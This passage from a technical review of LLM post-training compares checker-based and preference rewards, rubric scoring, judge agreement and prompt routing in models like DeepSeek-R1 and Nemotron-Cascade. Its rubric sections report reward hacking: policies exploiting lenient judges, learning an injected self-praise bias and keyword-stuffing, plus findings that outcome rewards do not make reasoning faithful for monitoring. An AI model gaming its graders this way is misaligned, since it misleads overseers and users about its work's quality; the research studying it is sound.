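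A second experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows RLVR bringing out an ability the model certainly already had. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without reasoning at length first. They trained it with GRPO in the mode without long reasoning, and its MATH score rose to 93.9%, almost the 94.5% it reached with long reasoning before this training.

### Replies from longer training

The main reply to Yue and colleagues was that their models had not trained long enough or on enough kinds of problems. One of the coding models they tested had trained for 832 steps. In *ProRL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions as well as math and code. To keep the policy from converging too early, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model. The trained model solved some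 puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. Training helped most where the starting model was weakest. On several math benchmarks, where the starting model was already strong, pass@k at high $k$ stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limit to a lack of signal on problems just beyond a model's reach, where a new approach would also help most. The paper adds outside structure, in the form of a curriculum, to make these problems informative enough for the reward to be useful. On this view, the limit comes from how developers choose and present problems rather than from the checker itself.

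Neither reply refutes the original measurements. They show that the result depends on how the model is trained, and that a common approach, fairly short training on familiar math problems, is most likely to improve the model's existing skills without adding new ones.

### Random rewards

Gains from training against a checker are harder to interpret because scores can also rise when rewards are random or go to wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and assigned rewards at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 21 points, compared with about 24 when they rewarded wrong answers and about 29 when they rewarded right ones. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little or nothing for most Llama and OLMo models.

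Random rewards contain no information about correctness, so the improvement had to come from the model. Shao and colleagues pointed to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency to reason by writing Python code, even though nothing runs it. The model is more accurate when it reasons this way, and training raised the share of such responses from about 65% to more than 90%. A random reward favours no response on average, but they argued that GRPO's clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. This strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, they argued, which happened to help in this case.

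Wu, Zhang and colleagues offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have already seen the MATH-500 benchmark. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model could complete the rest word for word in more than half of cases. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped but random ones did not. The two explanations are compatible, and both are reasons not to treat a gain on an old math benchmark as proof that the model learned something from the reward.

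This also affects how to read the direct comparisons. None of the eight runs in the main comparison by Yin and colleagues used a random reward, and their main results come from Qwen3 models. The near tie on MATH500 could mean the preference reward model identifies correct mathematics about as well as the checker. It could also mean that much of the gain needed little guidance from either. Qwen3 may not share the quirks of Qwen2.5-Math, but a run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on a meaningful score.

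### Where the 2026 evidence leaves the dispute

If RLVR only made a base model's most likely solutions even more likely, it should be possible to get the same effect without training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. They sampled from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, which makes likely responses much more likely. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On recent AIME problems, this method did not consistently improve on choosing the most likely token each time.

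The two models then generated text together. At each step, both predicted the next token from the text so far. If their most likely tokens matched, the base model sampled a token as usual. Otherwise, the trained model chose the token, which happened only about 4% of the time. On 120 AIME problems, the base model solved 10.0% on average, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%, so the combination achieved about nine-tenths of the trained model's gain.

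Part of the gain came from the first word. The trained model began nearly every response with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Most of the gain came from later choices, at points where the two models disagreed. When the researchers kept the opening but used the base model's own most likely token at those points, the score was only 14.7%, so the rest of the gain depended on the trained model's particular choices rather than on simply committing to one.

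This result partly supports both sides of the dispute. The base model wrote 96% of the text, so it could carry out the reasoning. But it did not reliably choose the right tokens at the few points that mattered, and no amount of sharpening its own probabilities would have fixed that. A borrowed token can also change everything the model writes after it. The combined responses were almost twice as long as the base model's.

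The evidence on coverage is also less one-sided than it was in 2025. In this experiment, the trained model solved 40% of the AIME problems within 16 attempts and the base model solved 30%. Yin and colleagues found their trained policies ahead at every $k$ up to 32. Neither result contradicts Yue and colleagues, whose base models often needed more attempts than that to catch up. But with only a few attempts per problem, the trained model solves more problems, as well as solving them more reliably.

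Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to raise the odds of solutions already within the base model's reach, by teaching it to choose better at a small number of points. Longer or better-arranged training seems able to extend that reach. Whether the extension counts as a new ability depends partly on how many attempts are allowed, because a language model gives almost every text some probability. The experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters, most of them much smaller, with far less training than the leading developers can afford, so they don't show how much the largest runs add.

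### Diversity, calibration and facts

The narrowing seen in pass@k also appears in the text of the responses. Across 16 responses to a problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced 3.2. The trained model also used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) describes the extreme case, entropy collapse, in which a policy becomes overconfident early in training and stops exploring. Such a policy produces few new responses for the checker to reward.

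Some of the lost variety can be recovered. The two models combined solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone, at almost the same accuracy per attempt. Running both models at every step takes too much compute for ordinary use, but the result shows that variety can be increased without an equal loss of accuracy.

Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else does not encourage calibration. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so the model gets the most reward by always guessing, and sounding sure does not lower that reward.

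Damani, Puri and colleagues measured the effect in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) by asking models to state their confidence. After ordinary RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, a 7-billion-parameter model was right 63% of the time, and its stated confidence was off by 0.37 on average. That is the error of a model that is right 63% of the time and always claims to be certain. They then subtracted a penalty from the reward. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the new reward is

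$$c - (q - c)^2.$$

For a policy that is right with probability $p$, the best stated confidence is $p$, and the expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This reward rises with accuracy, so the policy gains nothing by giving worse answers just because its confidence in them is easier to state accurately. The calibration error fell to 0.03 and accuracy stayed at about 62%. Overconfidence therefore comes from the pass-or-fail reward, and developers can correct it while still using a checker. Preference training has the same weakness. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave a calibration error of 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 after it, on a set of multiple-choice questions.

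Effects on factual accuracy are small in the controlled comparisons. In Tülu 3's 8B model, scores fell by 1.1 points on TruthfulQA, 0.5 on MMLU and 0.2 on PopQA. In the larger models the changes were smaller, with some scores rising and others falling. Yin and colleagues tested their policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. The base model and the policy trained on math with a checker both scored 43.4%, while the two policies trained with the Skywork reward model scored 49.0%. This is weak evidence of an advantage for preference rewards, because the difference is only 11 questions and policies trained with two smaller reward models from the same family scored 41.9% and 42.9%. Training with a math checker probably does little to improve or harm a model's knowledge of other subjects.

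*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether that reasoning clearly supports one answer. The first test cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how much the answer changes. The other has a second model predict the answer from the reasoning. Rewarding correct answers alone did not ensure either property, so a developer who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning can't assume that higher accuracy has made the reasoning more informative. The researchers added rewards aimed directly at both properties.

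## Turning open-ended quality into separate checks

A checker needs a known answer or a set of tests, and an essay or a reply to a patient usually has neither. But a doctor can often list several things that a good reply should contain and a few that it should avoid. Checking a reply against each item is easier than judging its overall quality. Such a list, written for one prompt or task, is called a rubric. Researchers have trained policies on rubric scores, and on similar scores built from written feedback, good sample answers or preference data.

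### Scoring a response against a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, created rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a language model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote a list of criteria, 7.5 on average. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response passes a pitfall criterion by avoiding the mistake. During training, a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the weight, the reward is

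$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose the prompt is "My nose is bleeding. What should I do?" Response A is "Sit down, lean forward and pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 to 15 minutes. Don't blow your nose for the rest of the day." Response B is "Tilt your head back and pinch the soft part of your nose for 10 minutes. See a doctor if it's still bleeding after that, and don't blow your nose today." Tilting the head back is a common mistake that makes blood run down the throat.

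| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential: says to pinch the soft part of the nose for at least 10 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Important: says when to get medical help | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Optional: says not to blow the nose afterwards | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pitfall: avoids telling the person to tilt their head back | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Total** | 2.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
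| **Reward** | | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With equal weights, both responses would score 0.75. If the rubric had omitted the pitfall, B would score 1.00 and A only 0.65, so training would favour the response with the harmful advice.

The judge only has to decide whether the response contains certain advice, so it doesn't need to know how to treat a nosebleed. That decision is much closer to something a program could check. The medical knowledge is in the criteria and their weights, which a person or a model still had to choose. Gunjal and colleagues point out that matching a known answer is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

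Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, had five annotators assess 500 model outputs to test whether narrower questions lead to more agreement. Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance-level agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was 0.42 for broad questions such as "Is this good medical advice?" and 0.73 for specific ones, such as whether the response recommended only drugs on an approved list and warned of dangerous combinations. Ball's company promotes this approach, so independent results would carry more weight. A response could also pass the narrower check and still be poor advice.

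Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They also tried having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single rating from 1 to 10, which did better overall than the weighted sum. The table gives this variant's results on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians.

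| Basis for the judge's rating in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. But HealthBench also scores responses against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the tests, so the policy may have partly learned to produce responses that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond is a more independent test because its multiple-choice questions have known answers. The relative gain over ratings without a rubric was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

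Writing a rubric for each prompt mattered more than weighting its criteria by importance. A fixed list of four general criteria, such as being concise and free of errors, did worse than prompt-specific rubrics. Removing the importance labels from the prompt-specific rubrics raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

### Yes-or-no principles from human feedback

Whoever writes a rubric has to anticipate what will matter in a response. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, instead took criteria from people's comments on actual responses. It started with 40,821 samples from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 data, each with a prompt, two responses and up to three written comments on each response. DeepSeek-V3 turned the comments into principles with yes-or-no verdicts, such as "code readability: no", and quoted the words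 that supported each one.

The researchers removed principles whose quotations didn't match the comment, and those that a response only partly met. They kept a principle only if every other annotator of that response had raised a similar point. This reduced about 1.2 million principles to 100,000, or 33,000 after combining those with the same meaning. Three volunteers checked 126 of the principles against the original comments. The majority judged 88.9% faithful, although the volunteers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.447).

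The reward model reads a prompt, a response and one principle, then predicts "Yes" or "No". Its score is

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No}).$$

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.1, the reward is about 2.2. A reward of 0 means the model gives both answers the same probability, so the score has a natural zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack.

Wang and colleagues compared this reward model with a Bradley–Terry model trained on preference data for the same prompts and responses. The new model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, against 78.5% and 68.9% for the Bradley–Terry model. It did better on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response is more elaborate (80.5% to 64.2%), but worse on the easy ones (85.5% to 89.2%). Naming a principle apparently makes the reward model less likely to favour length and formatting.

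Some of the advantage came from choosing a suitable principle for each category of test question. When the researchers used "accuracy of information" for every question, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%, leaving a lead of only 2 points on JudgeBench.

They also trained Qwen3-32B with GRPO. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a chat test judged by a model, rose from 44.0% to 55.6% with their reward model and to 47.5% with the Bradley–Terry model. But for this experiment they used a version of their reward model that reasons before judging, which takes more than 100 times as long as scoring a response directly. The Bradley–Terry model didn't reason first, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the principles.

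### Checkable points from a good answer

A model-based verifier can compare a response with a reference answer when that answer is short. With a reference essay, the difficulty is deciding which parts a good response has to share. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points of each reference and pick out keywords for each point, amounting to about 15% of the text. During training, a program looks for these keywords in the response. For one key point, with keyword sequences $K_z$ in the reference and $K_y$ in the response, the score is

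$$\frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z, K_y)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y)\big)},$$

where LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that appears in the same order in both. Suppose the reference contains "lean forward", "pinch" and "10 minutes", in that order. A response with all three in order scores 1, and one that omits "lean forward" scores 2/3. One that goes through the whole list twice scores 3/6, because the repeats lengthen $K_y$.

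For each key point, the program takes the best match among three references, then averages these scores over all the key points. It averages the result with a style score, which comes from short Python functions that check features such as length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini also writes these functions. No model judges the responses during training, so each step takes 0.7% longer than with random rewards, compared with 8.3% longer for a preference reward model.

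Keyword matching doesn't account for meaning. A response loses credit if it says "squeeze" instead of "pinch", but it still gets credit for "lean forward" if it says "never lean forward". Even so, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model trained this way averaged 31.1 on five instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 28.8 when Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B was the reward model and 28.3 when GPT-4o-mini judged responses against rubrics. With 7 billion parameters, the averages were 39.8, 37.3 and 37.2, respectively. The preference reward model had no access to the references, so part of the gain may come from using them.

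The exact formula mattered a great deal. When Jiang and colleagues rewarded the share of keywords present, ignoring order and repetition, the smaller model's average fell to 17.8. The policy had learned to write very long responses that covered more keywords.

### Rules from preference data

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, extracted rules from pairs of better and worse responses. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned about why the chosen response was better in each of 256 pairs from UltraFeedback. It then extracted rules from its reasoning and merged duplicates, leaving 1–2% of the original list. One rule requires conciseness by "eliminating redundancy", and another requires the model to avoid assumptions when a request is ambiguous.

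The same rules apply to every prompt. Llama-3-8B-Instruct judges whether a response satisfies each one, and the reward is the rescaled share of rules satisfied plus the score from a preference reward model. Wang and Xiong trained Llama-3-8B on this combined reward with GRPO. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 was 21.6%. With the preference reward model alone, it was 15.1%, or 16.8% after they tuned the training to control length.

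The judge's instructions also told it to pass a response only if it was concise. Without that instruction, the win rate was 16.5%, about the same as the best baseline, so most of the gain depended on asking for brevity and not on the extracted rules alone. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. When Wang and Xiong sampled each verdict 100 times, it gave its more common answer about 83% of the time on average.

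### How far judges agree

On some tasks, model judges agree with people at least as often as people agree with each other. Across 4,052 checks of financial reports in *FinResearchBench II* (2026), models agreed with experts 84.8% of the time on average, and experts agreed with each other 81.1% of the time. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement between models and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, agreement was 83% when the model had to match at least one expert, but 51% when it had to match the majority.

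Percentages like these include agreement by chance. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria for research reports, but their kappa of 0.532 implies that chance would have produced about 54% agreement. They agreed least on reports from the strongest of three systems (kappa 0.398) and most on those from the weakest (0.654), so judging may get harder as training improves a model.

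Clarifying criteria that judges interpret differently can make the judges agree more with each other without bringing them closer to human ratings. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of rubrics that divided a panel of five judges. They measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. On news summaries, alpha rose by 0.069, but the judges came no closer to expert ratings. On HealthBench, where alpha started at only 0.375, clarification improved neither the judges' agreement with each other nor their agreement with experts.

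### Undeserved credit and missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared judges used in training with a panel of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini, the judge that Gunjal and colleagues used, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. In science, it gave undeserved credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld credit on 4.4%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both subjects.

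They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each judge and tracked the criteria that the judge newly counted as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical judge, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges tended to give full credit for meeting part of a criterion, to infer statements that the response never made, and to accept text that was only on the right topic. In the nosebleed example, one such mistake on the last criterion would raise B's score from 0.69 to 1.00.

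A better judge can't fix an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including certain content, and only 9% depended on the response being accurate or leaving something out. A policy could therefore score higher by adding material, even if some of it was wrong. The panel's models have their own biases, but the large gap between their verdicts with and without the rubric is good evidence that the criteria missed something important.

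Vague criteria cause similar problems. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes an underspecified criterion that gave full credit to a cautious response that never answered the question.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) added biases to a judge to see whether a policy would find them. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without an added bias, but lowered it to 36.1 when responses that praised themselves earned a bonus. The policy learned to exploit the added bias in six of eight experiments. In the other two, the rewarded behaviour may have been too rare for the policy to discover.

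### Attempts to make rubrics harder to exploit

A stronger judge helps, but it can cost too much to use on every response in training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge and ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so the policy couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, which keeps GRPO's comparison fair.

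Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter model's score from the training judge on difficult HealthBench prompts rose to 72%. Its score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much to run as the training judge, peaked at 31.2% and then fell. Dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score Claude gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on a science benchmark. Peak scores hardly changed, and the science scores still fell 16.4 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Dropout slows the decline, but a developer would still need to stop training early.

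Other researchers change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects before training, while *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria during training once they no longer separate good responses from bad ones. *RuACT* (2026) found that 61% of criteria, counted across prompts, gave every response the same verdict. Such criteria don't affect how GRPO compares responses within a group. *RuACT* splits a criterion into narrower ones if every response passes it, and gives the policy guidance on what is missing if every response fails.

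Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific errors. Gunjal and colleagues had already included pitfall criteria written by a model, but removing these criteria left the HealthBench score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that predicting a model's most important mistakes often takes human intuition and expert knowledge.

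## Dividing prompts between checkers and preference models

A general assistant has to solve equations and write condolence letters. The simplest way to train for both is to train a single policy on all the prompts and send each prompt to the kind of reward that suits it, which developers often call routing. A math problem goes to a checker, and a request for a letter goes to a preference reward model.

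DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 this way in 2024. Rules checked final answers to math problems against known results, and test cases scored programs. DeepSeek used rules wherever it could because a policy has less opportunity to exploit them. A reward model handled the remaining prompts, including some with right answers. If a prompt had a free-form reference answer, the reward model judged whether the response matched it. For creative writing, which had no reference, it scored the response given only the prompt.

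### Choosing a reward for each prompt

DeepSeek kept this division for R1's second stage of reinforcement learning. As *DeepSeek-R1* describes it, the reward for a response depended on which dataset the prompt came from:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{language}} + \begin{cases} r_{\text{rules}} & \text{math, code, science and logic} \\ r_{\text{helpful}} + r_{\text{format}} & \text{general prompts} \\ r_{\text{safe}} + r_{\text{format}} & \text{safety prompts} \end{cases}$$

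R1's reward for reasoning in one language applied to every prompt. The pool held about 80,000 reasoning prompts, 66,000 general ones and 12,000 for safety. The stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek added the general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports one of the few direct tests of routing. NVIDIA trained this family of models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in stages, starting with a preference reward model. In an early experiment, including math prompts in that stage lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%, even though a later stage trained on math with a checker. NVIDIA then removed math and competitive programming from the preference stage. The effect is small for a 30-problem test, but it is consistent with the controlled comparisons in which a checker beat a good preference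 reward model by a few points.

The preference reward model was also unreliable on some open-ended prompts. When NVIDIA used prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data, the scores became misleading and training often became unstable or collapsed. NVIDIA therefore took the prompts for this stage from the reward model's preference data.

StepFun, a Chinese developer, sorted prompts by whether a model could check the answers. Its STEP3-VL-10B answers questions about images as well as text. According to the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS-120B examined each candidate prompt four times, and StepFun kept the prompt for correctness training only if all four verdicts agreed. The same model then checked answers during training and could reject a correct answer that rested on faulty reasoning. For tasks such as locating an object in an image, a program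 measured how close the response came to the known position.

StepFun used a second reward system for prompts without a definite answer. A judge compared each response with one from a stronger model, reasoned about the difference and gave a score. One penalty discouraged mixing languages. Others concerned truthfulness, discouraging unjustified confidence and reducing the reward to zero if a response included a made-up reference.

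*GLM-5* (2026) describes a less strict division. Its general training stage combines rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. According to the report, rules are precise, while outcome reward models are efficient and give low-variance scores but are easier for policies to exploit. The signals vary by task, and the developers also use human-written responses to guide style.

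The table compares four recipes. The last is from *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, in which Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter successor to NVIDIA's earlier models.

| Model | Prompts scored for correctness | Prompts scored for preference | Order and length | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | Math, code, science, logic | General requests and safety | 1,300 steps with rules, then 400 that also include preferences | AlpacaEval 2 rose from 62.1 to 87.6 and AIME 2024 from 78.1 to 79.8 |
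| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Checkable instructions, math, code, software repair | Chat and other general prompts | Preferences for about 800 steps, instructions for 3,000, then math, code and software | Between the start of reinforcement learning and the end of the code stage, ArenaHard rose from 70.0 to 87.8 and AIME 2025 from 72.8 to 80.5 |
| STEP3-VL-10B | Math, science, puzzles, charts, locating objects | Open-ended requests | Correctness for 600 iterations, preferences for 300, then 500 on combining draft answers | Reasoning and perception scores rose throughout the first 600 iterations |
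| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Checkable instructions, science questions, tool use, code, software repair | Chat and safety | Instructions for 180 steps, mixed tasks for 70, distillation for 40–50, preferences for 30, then long documents, code and software | IFBench was 83.1 with instruction training and 82.9 in the final model |

The step counts are hard to compare because the number of responses per step differs between models. Multiplying steps by prompts per step and responses per prompt gives about 1.2 million preference-scored responses for STEP3-VL-10B, 820,000 for Nemotron-Cascade 8B and 61,000 for the preference stage of Nemotron-Cascade 2. If R1's second stage kept the batch size of its first, its last 400 steps used about 205,000 responses, some of them to reasoning prompts. Developers evidently disagree about how much preference training a model needs.

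The table shows changes over whole stages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of routing, but R1's scores suggest what each kind of reward contributed. An earlier stage, with rule-based rewards and the language term, raised AIME 2024 from 59.0 to 74.0 and lowered ArenaHard, a chat test, from 77.0 to 73.2. The second stage raised ArenaHard from 75.6 to 92.3, and most of that gain probably came from the preference rewards. However, the two stages started from different models, and DeepSeek's scores for the second stage don't separate its last 400 steps from the 1,300 before them.

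### Why order matters

Training in stages can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an earlier ability while learning a new one. *Nemotron-Cascade* gives scores after each stage, so such losses are visible. The table shows scores for the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without long reasoning. The model used long reasoning on every benchmark except IFEval. LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems.

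| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After preferences | After instructions | After math | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 |
| AIME 2025 (math) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 |

The preference stage raised the code score by more than 10 points without using any code prompts. NVIDIA says this happened because the reward model discouraged repetition and verbosity, which helped the policy to reason within its length limit. But the stage also lowered the IFEval score by about 20 points, because the reward model favoured qualities that conflicted with strict instructions. For example, a response that people would like better can still break a word limit.

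Training against an instruction checker more than reversed that loss on IFEval but lowered the ArenaHard score by about 2 points. The later math and code stages changed both scores only slightly. *Nemotron-Cascade* argues that reinforcement learning forgets less than training on fixed examples because the policy keeps generating its own responses, so old behaviour continues to appear and survives if it still earns a reward. This argument assumes that the rewards mostly agree, and the fall in IFEval shows how much a model can lose when they don't.

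NVIDIA tried the preference and instruction stages in reverse order for this model and reports much worse results, but gives no figures. It had also tried running math and code before preferences, but starting math from a preference-trained model worked better because that model was already more accurate and needed fewer steps of math training. Running the instruction stage before math made little difference to the math results.

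The same company trained Nemotron-Cascade 2 on instructions first and preferences later. This order made sense because Yang and colleagues found that instruction training could damage chat quality, while their new preference stage had a negligible effect on instruction following. The preference stage could therefore repair chat quality afterwards. The final score on IFBench, another test of checkable instructions, was within 0.3 points of the score after instruction training.

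Several changes could explain why the preference stage had become less harmful. The first model learned from a reward model that gave each response a single score, with no KL penalty. The second model learned from a much larger judge that reasoned about pairs of responses, with a KL coefficient of 0.03, and saw less than a tenth as many responses in that stage. Comparing the two models can't show which change mattered, but a developer who copies the new order without the new judge and the shorter stage might see the earlier harm return.

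Whether the policy uses long reasoning can matter too. Yang and colleagues tried preference training both with and without it. Chat scores improved slightly, but instruction following fell so far that they couldn't fully recover the earlier gains. They therefore trained only with long reasoning.

DeepSeek and StepFun both began with correctness training and added preference rewards later. StepFun said it wanted to build reasoning first and then adjust the model to people's preferences. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* includes ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) for the image encoder, the optimizer and a change to the network's layers. None of them tests the order of rewards, so any benefit from this design choice is unmeasured.

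### Mixing proportions and reward scale

A developer can avoid some problems caused by training order by training on all the prompts together, but then has to decide how many of each kind to include. The chosen proportions can also differ from the ones that affect training, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same reward, and checkers produce far more of these ties than preference reward models do.

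Suppose each batch has 64 math prompts and 64 chat prompts, with eight responses to each. If the policy solves each math problem half the time, nearly all the math groups contain both right and wrong responses and so provide a training signal, and the two kinds of prompt contribute about equally. At 90% accuracy, only about 36 of the 64 math groups are mixed, so math accounts for 36% of the groups that provide a signal. At 98% accuracy, math's share falls to 13%. The policy would be learning mostly from preferences even though the mix of prompts had not changed.

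Replacing solved problems with harder ones can slow this drift. In its math stage, after each pass through the data, NVIDIA removed problems that the policy always or never solved. It put back 10% of the removed hard problems, in case the policy had since learned to solve them, and 1% of the easy ones, in case it had forgotten how. About 90% of the samples then carried a useful signal. In the instruction stages of both models, NVIDIA filtered out groups whose responses all passed or all failed.

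Differences in reward scale are another difficulty. A checker might return 0 or 1 while a preference reward model's scores range over ten points. GRPO removes this difference when it divides by each group's standard deviation. An algorithm that doesn't rescale each group, such as basic PPO, would give more weight to the reward with the larger range. StepFun used PPO but trained on the two kinds of reward in separate stages, so no batch contained both.

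Even with GRPO, the size of a penalty matters within a group. In math, NVIDIA gave responses that switched languages a score of −1, compared with 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. The same penalty made the model worse at code, so NVIDIA changed the score there to 0. If seven of eight programs are wrong and the eighth switches languages, scoring the eighth −1 gives each wrong program an advantage of about +0.38, and training makes those programs more likely. If the eighth scores 0, all eight tie and the policy learns nothing from them. Preference scores have no fixed lower limit, so when using them NVIDIA penalised a response that switched languages by giving it the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

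Mixing also causes practical problems. Chat, math and code need different response lengths and take different amounts of time to score. In Nemotron-Cascade 2's code stage, running the 2,048 programs from one step took about seven minutes on 384 processor cores. Training on a mixed batch would have to wait for the slowest checks. Separate stages also let developers choose settings for each task. NVIDIA's first Nemotron-Cascade model wrote up to 12,000 tokens per response in its preference stage and up to 40,000 in math.

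Some tasks mix well. Yang and colleagues trained on a blend of 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output, such as filling in a required format. None of their benchmark scores fell, and some rose. The three tasks took similar amounts of time to generate and check. In a later stage on long documents, however, adding other kinds of task lowered scores on unrelated benchmarks. The effect therefore depends on which tasks a developer combines, but these results don't identify the best proportions.

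### Training specialists and merging them

Developers can also route prompts to separate models and merge the results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement-learning stage entirely with on-policy distillation, in which the final model learned from specialist models. DeepSeek trained a specialist for each domain, first on sample answers and then using GRPO with rewards suited to that domain. It also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the length penalty.

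Yang and colleagues used a similar method in the middle of their sequence and describe how it works. The model being trained, called the student, writes a response, and a teacher for that type of prompt evaluates each token. The advantage of token $y_t$ is

$$a_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

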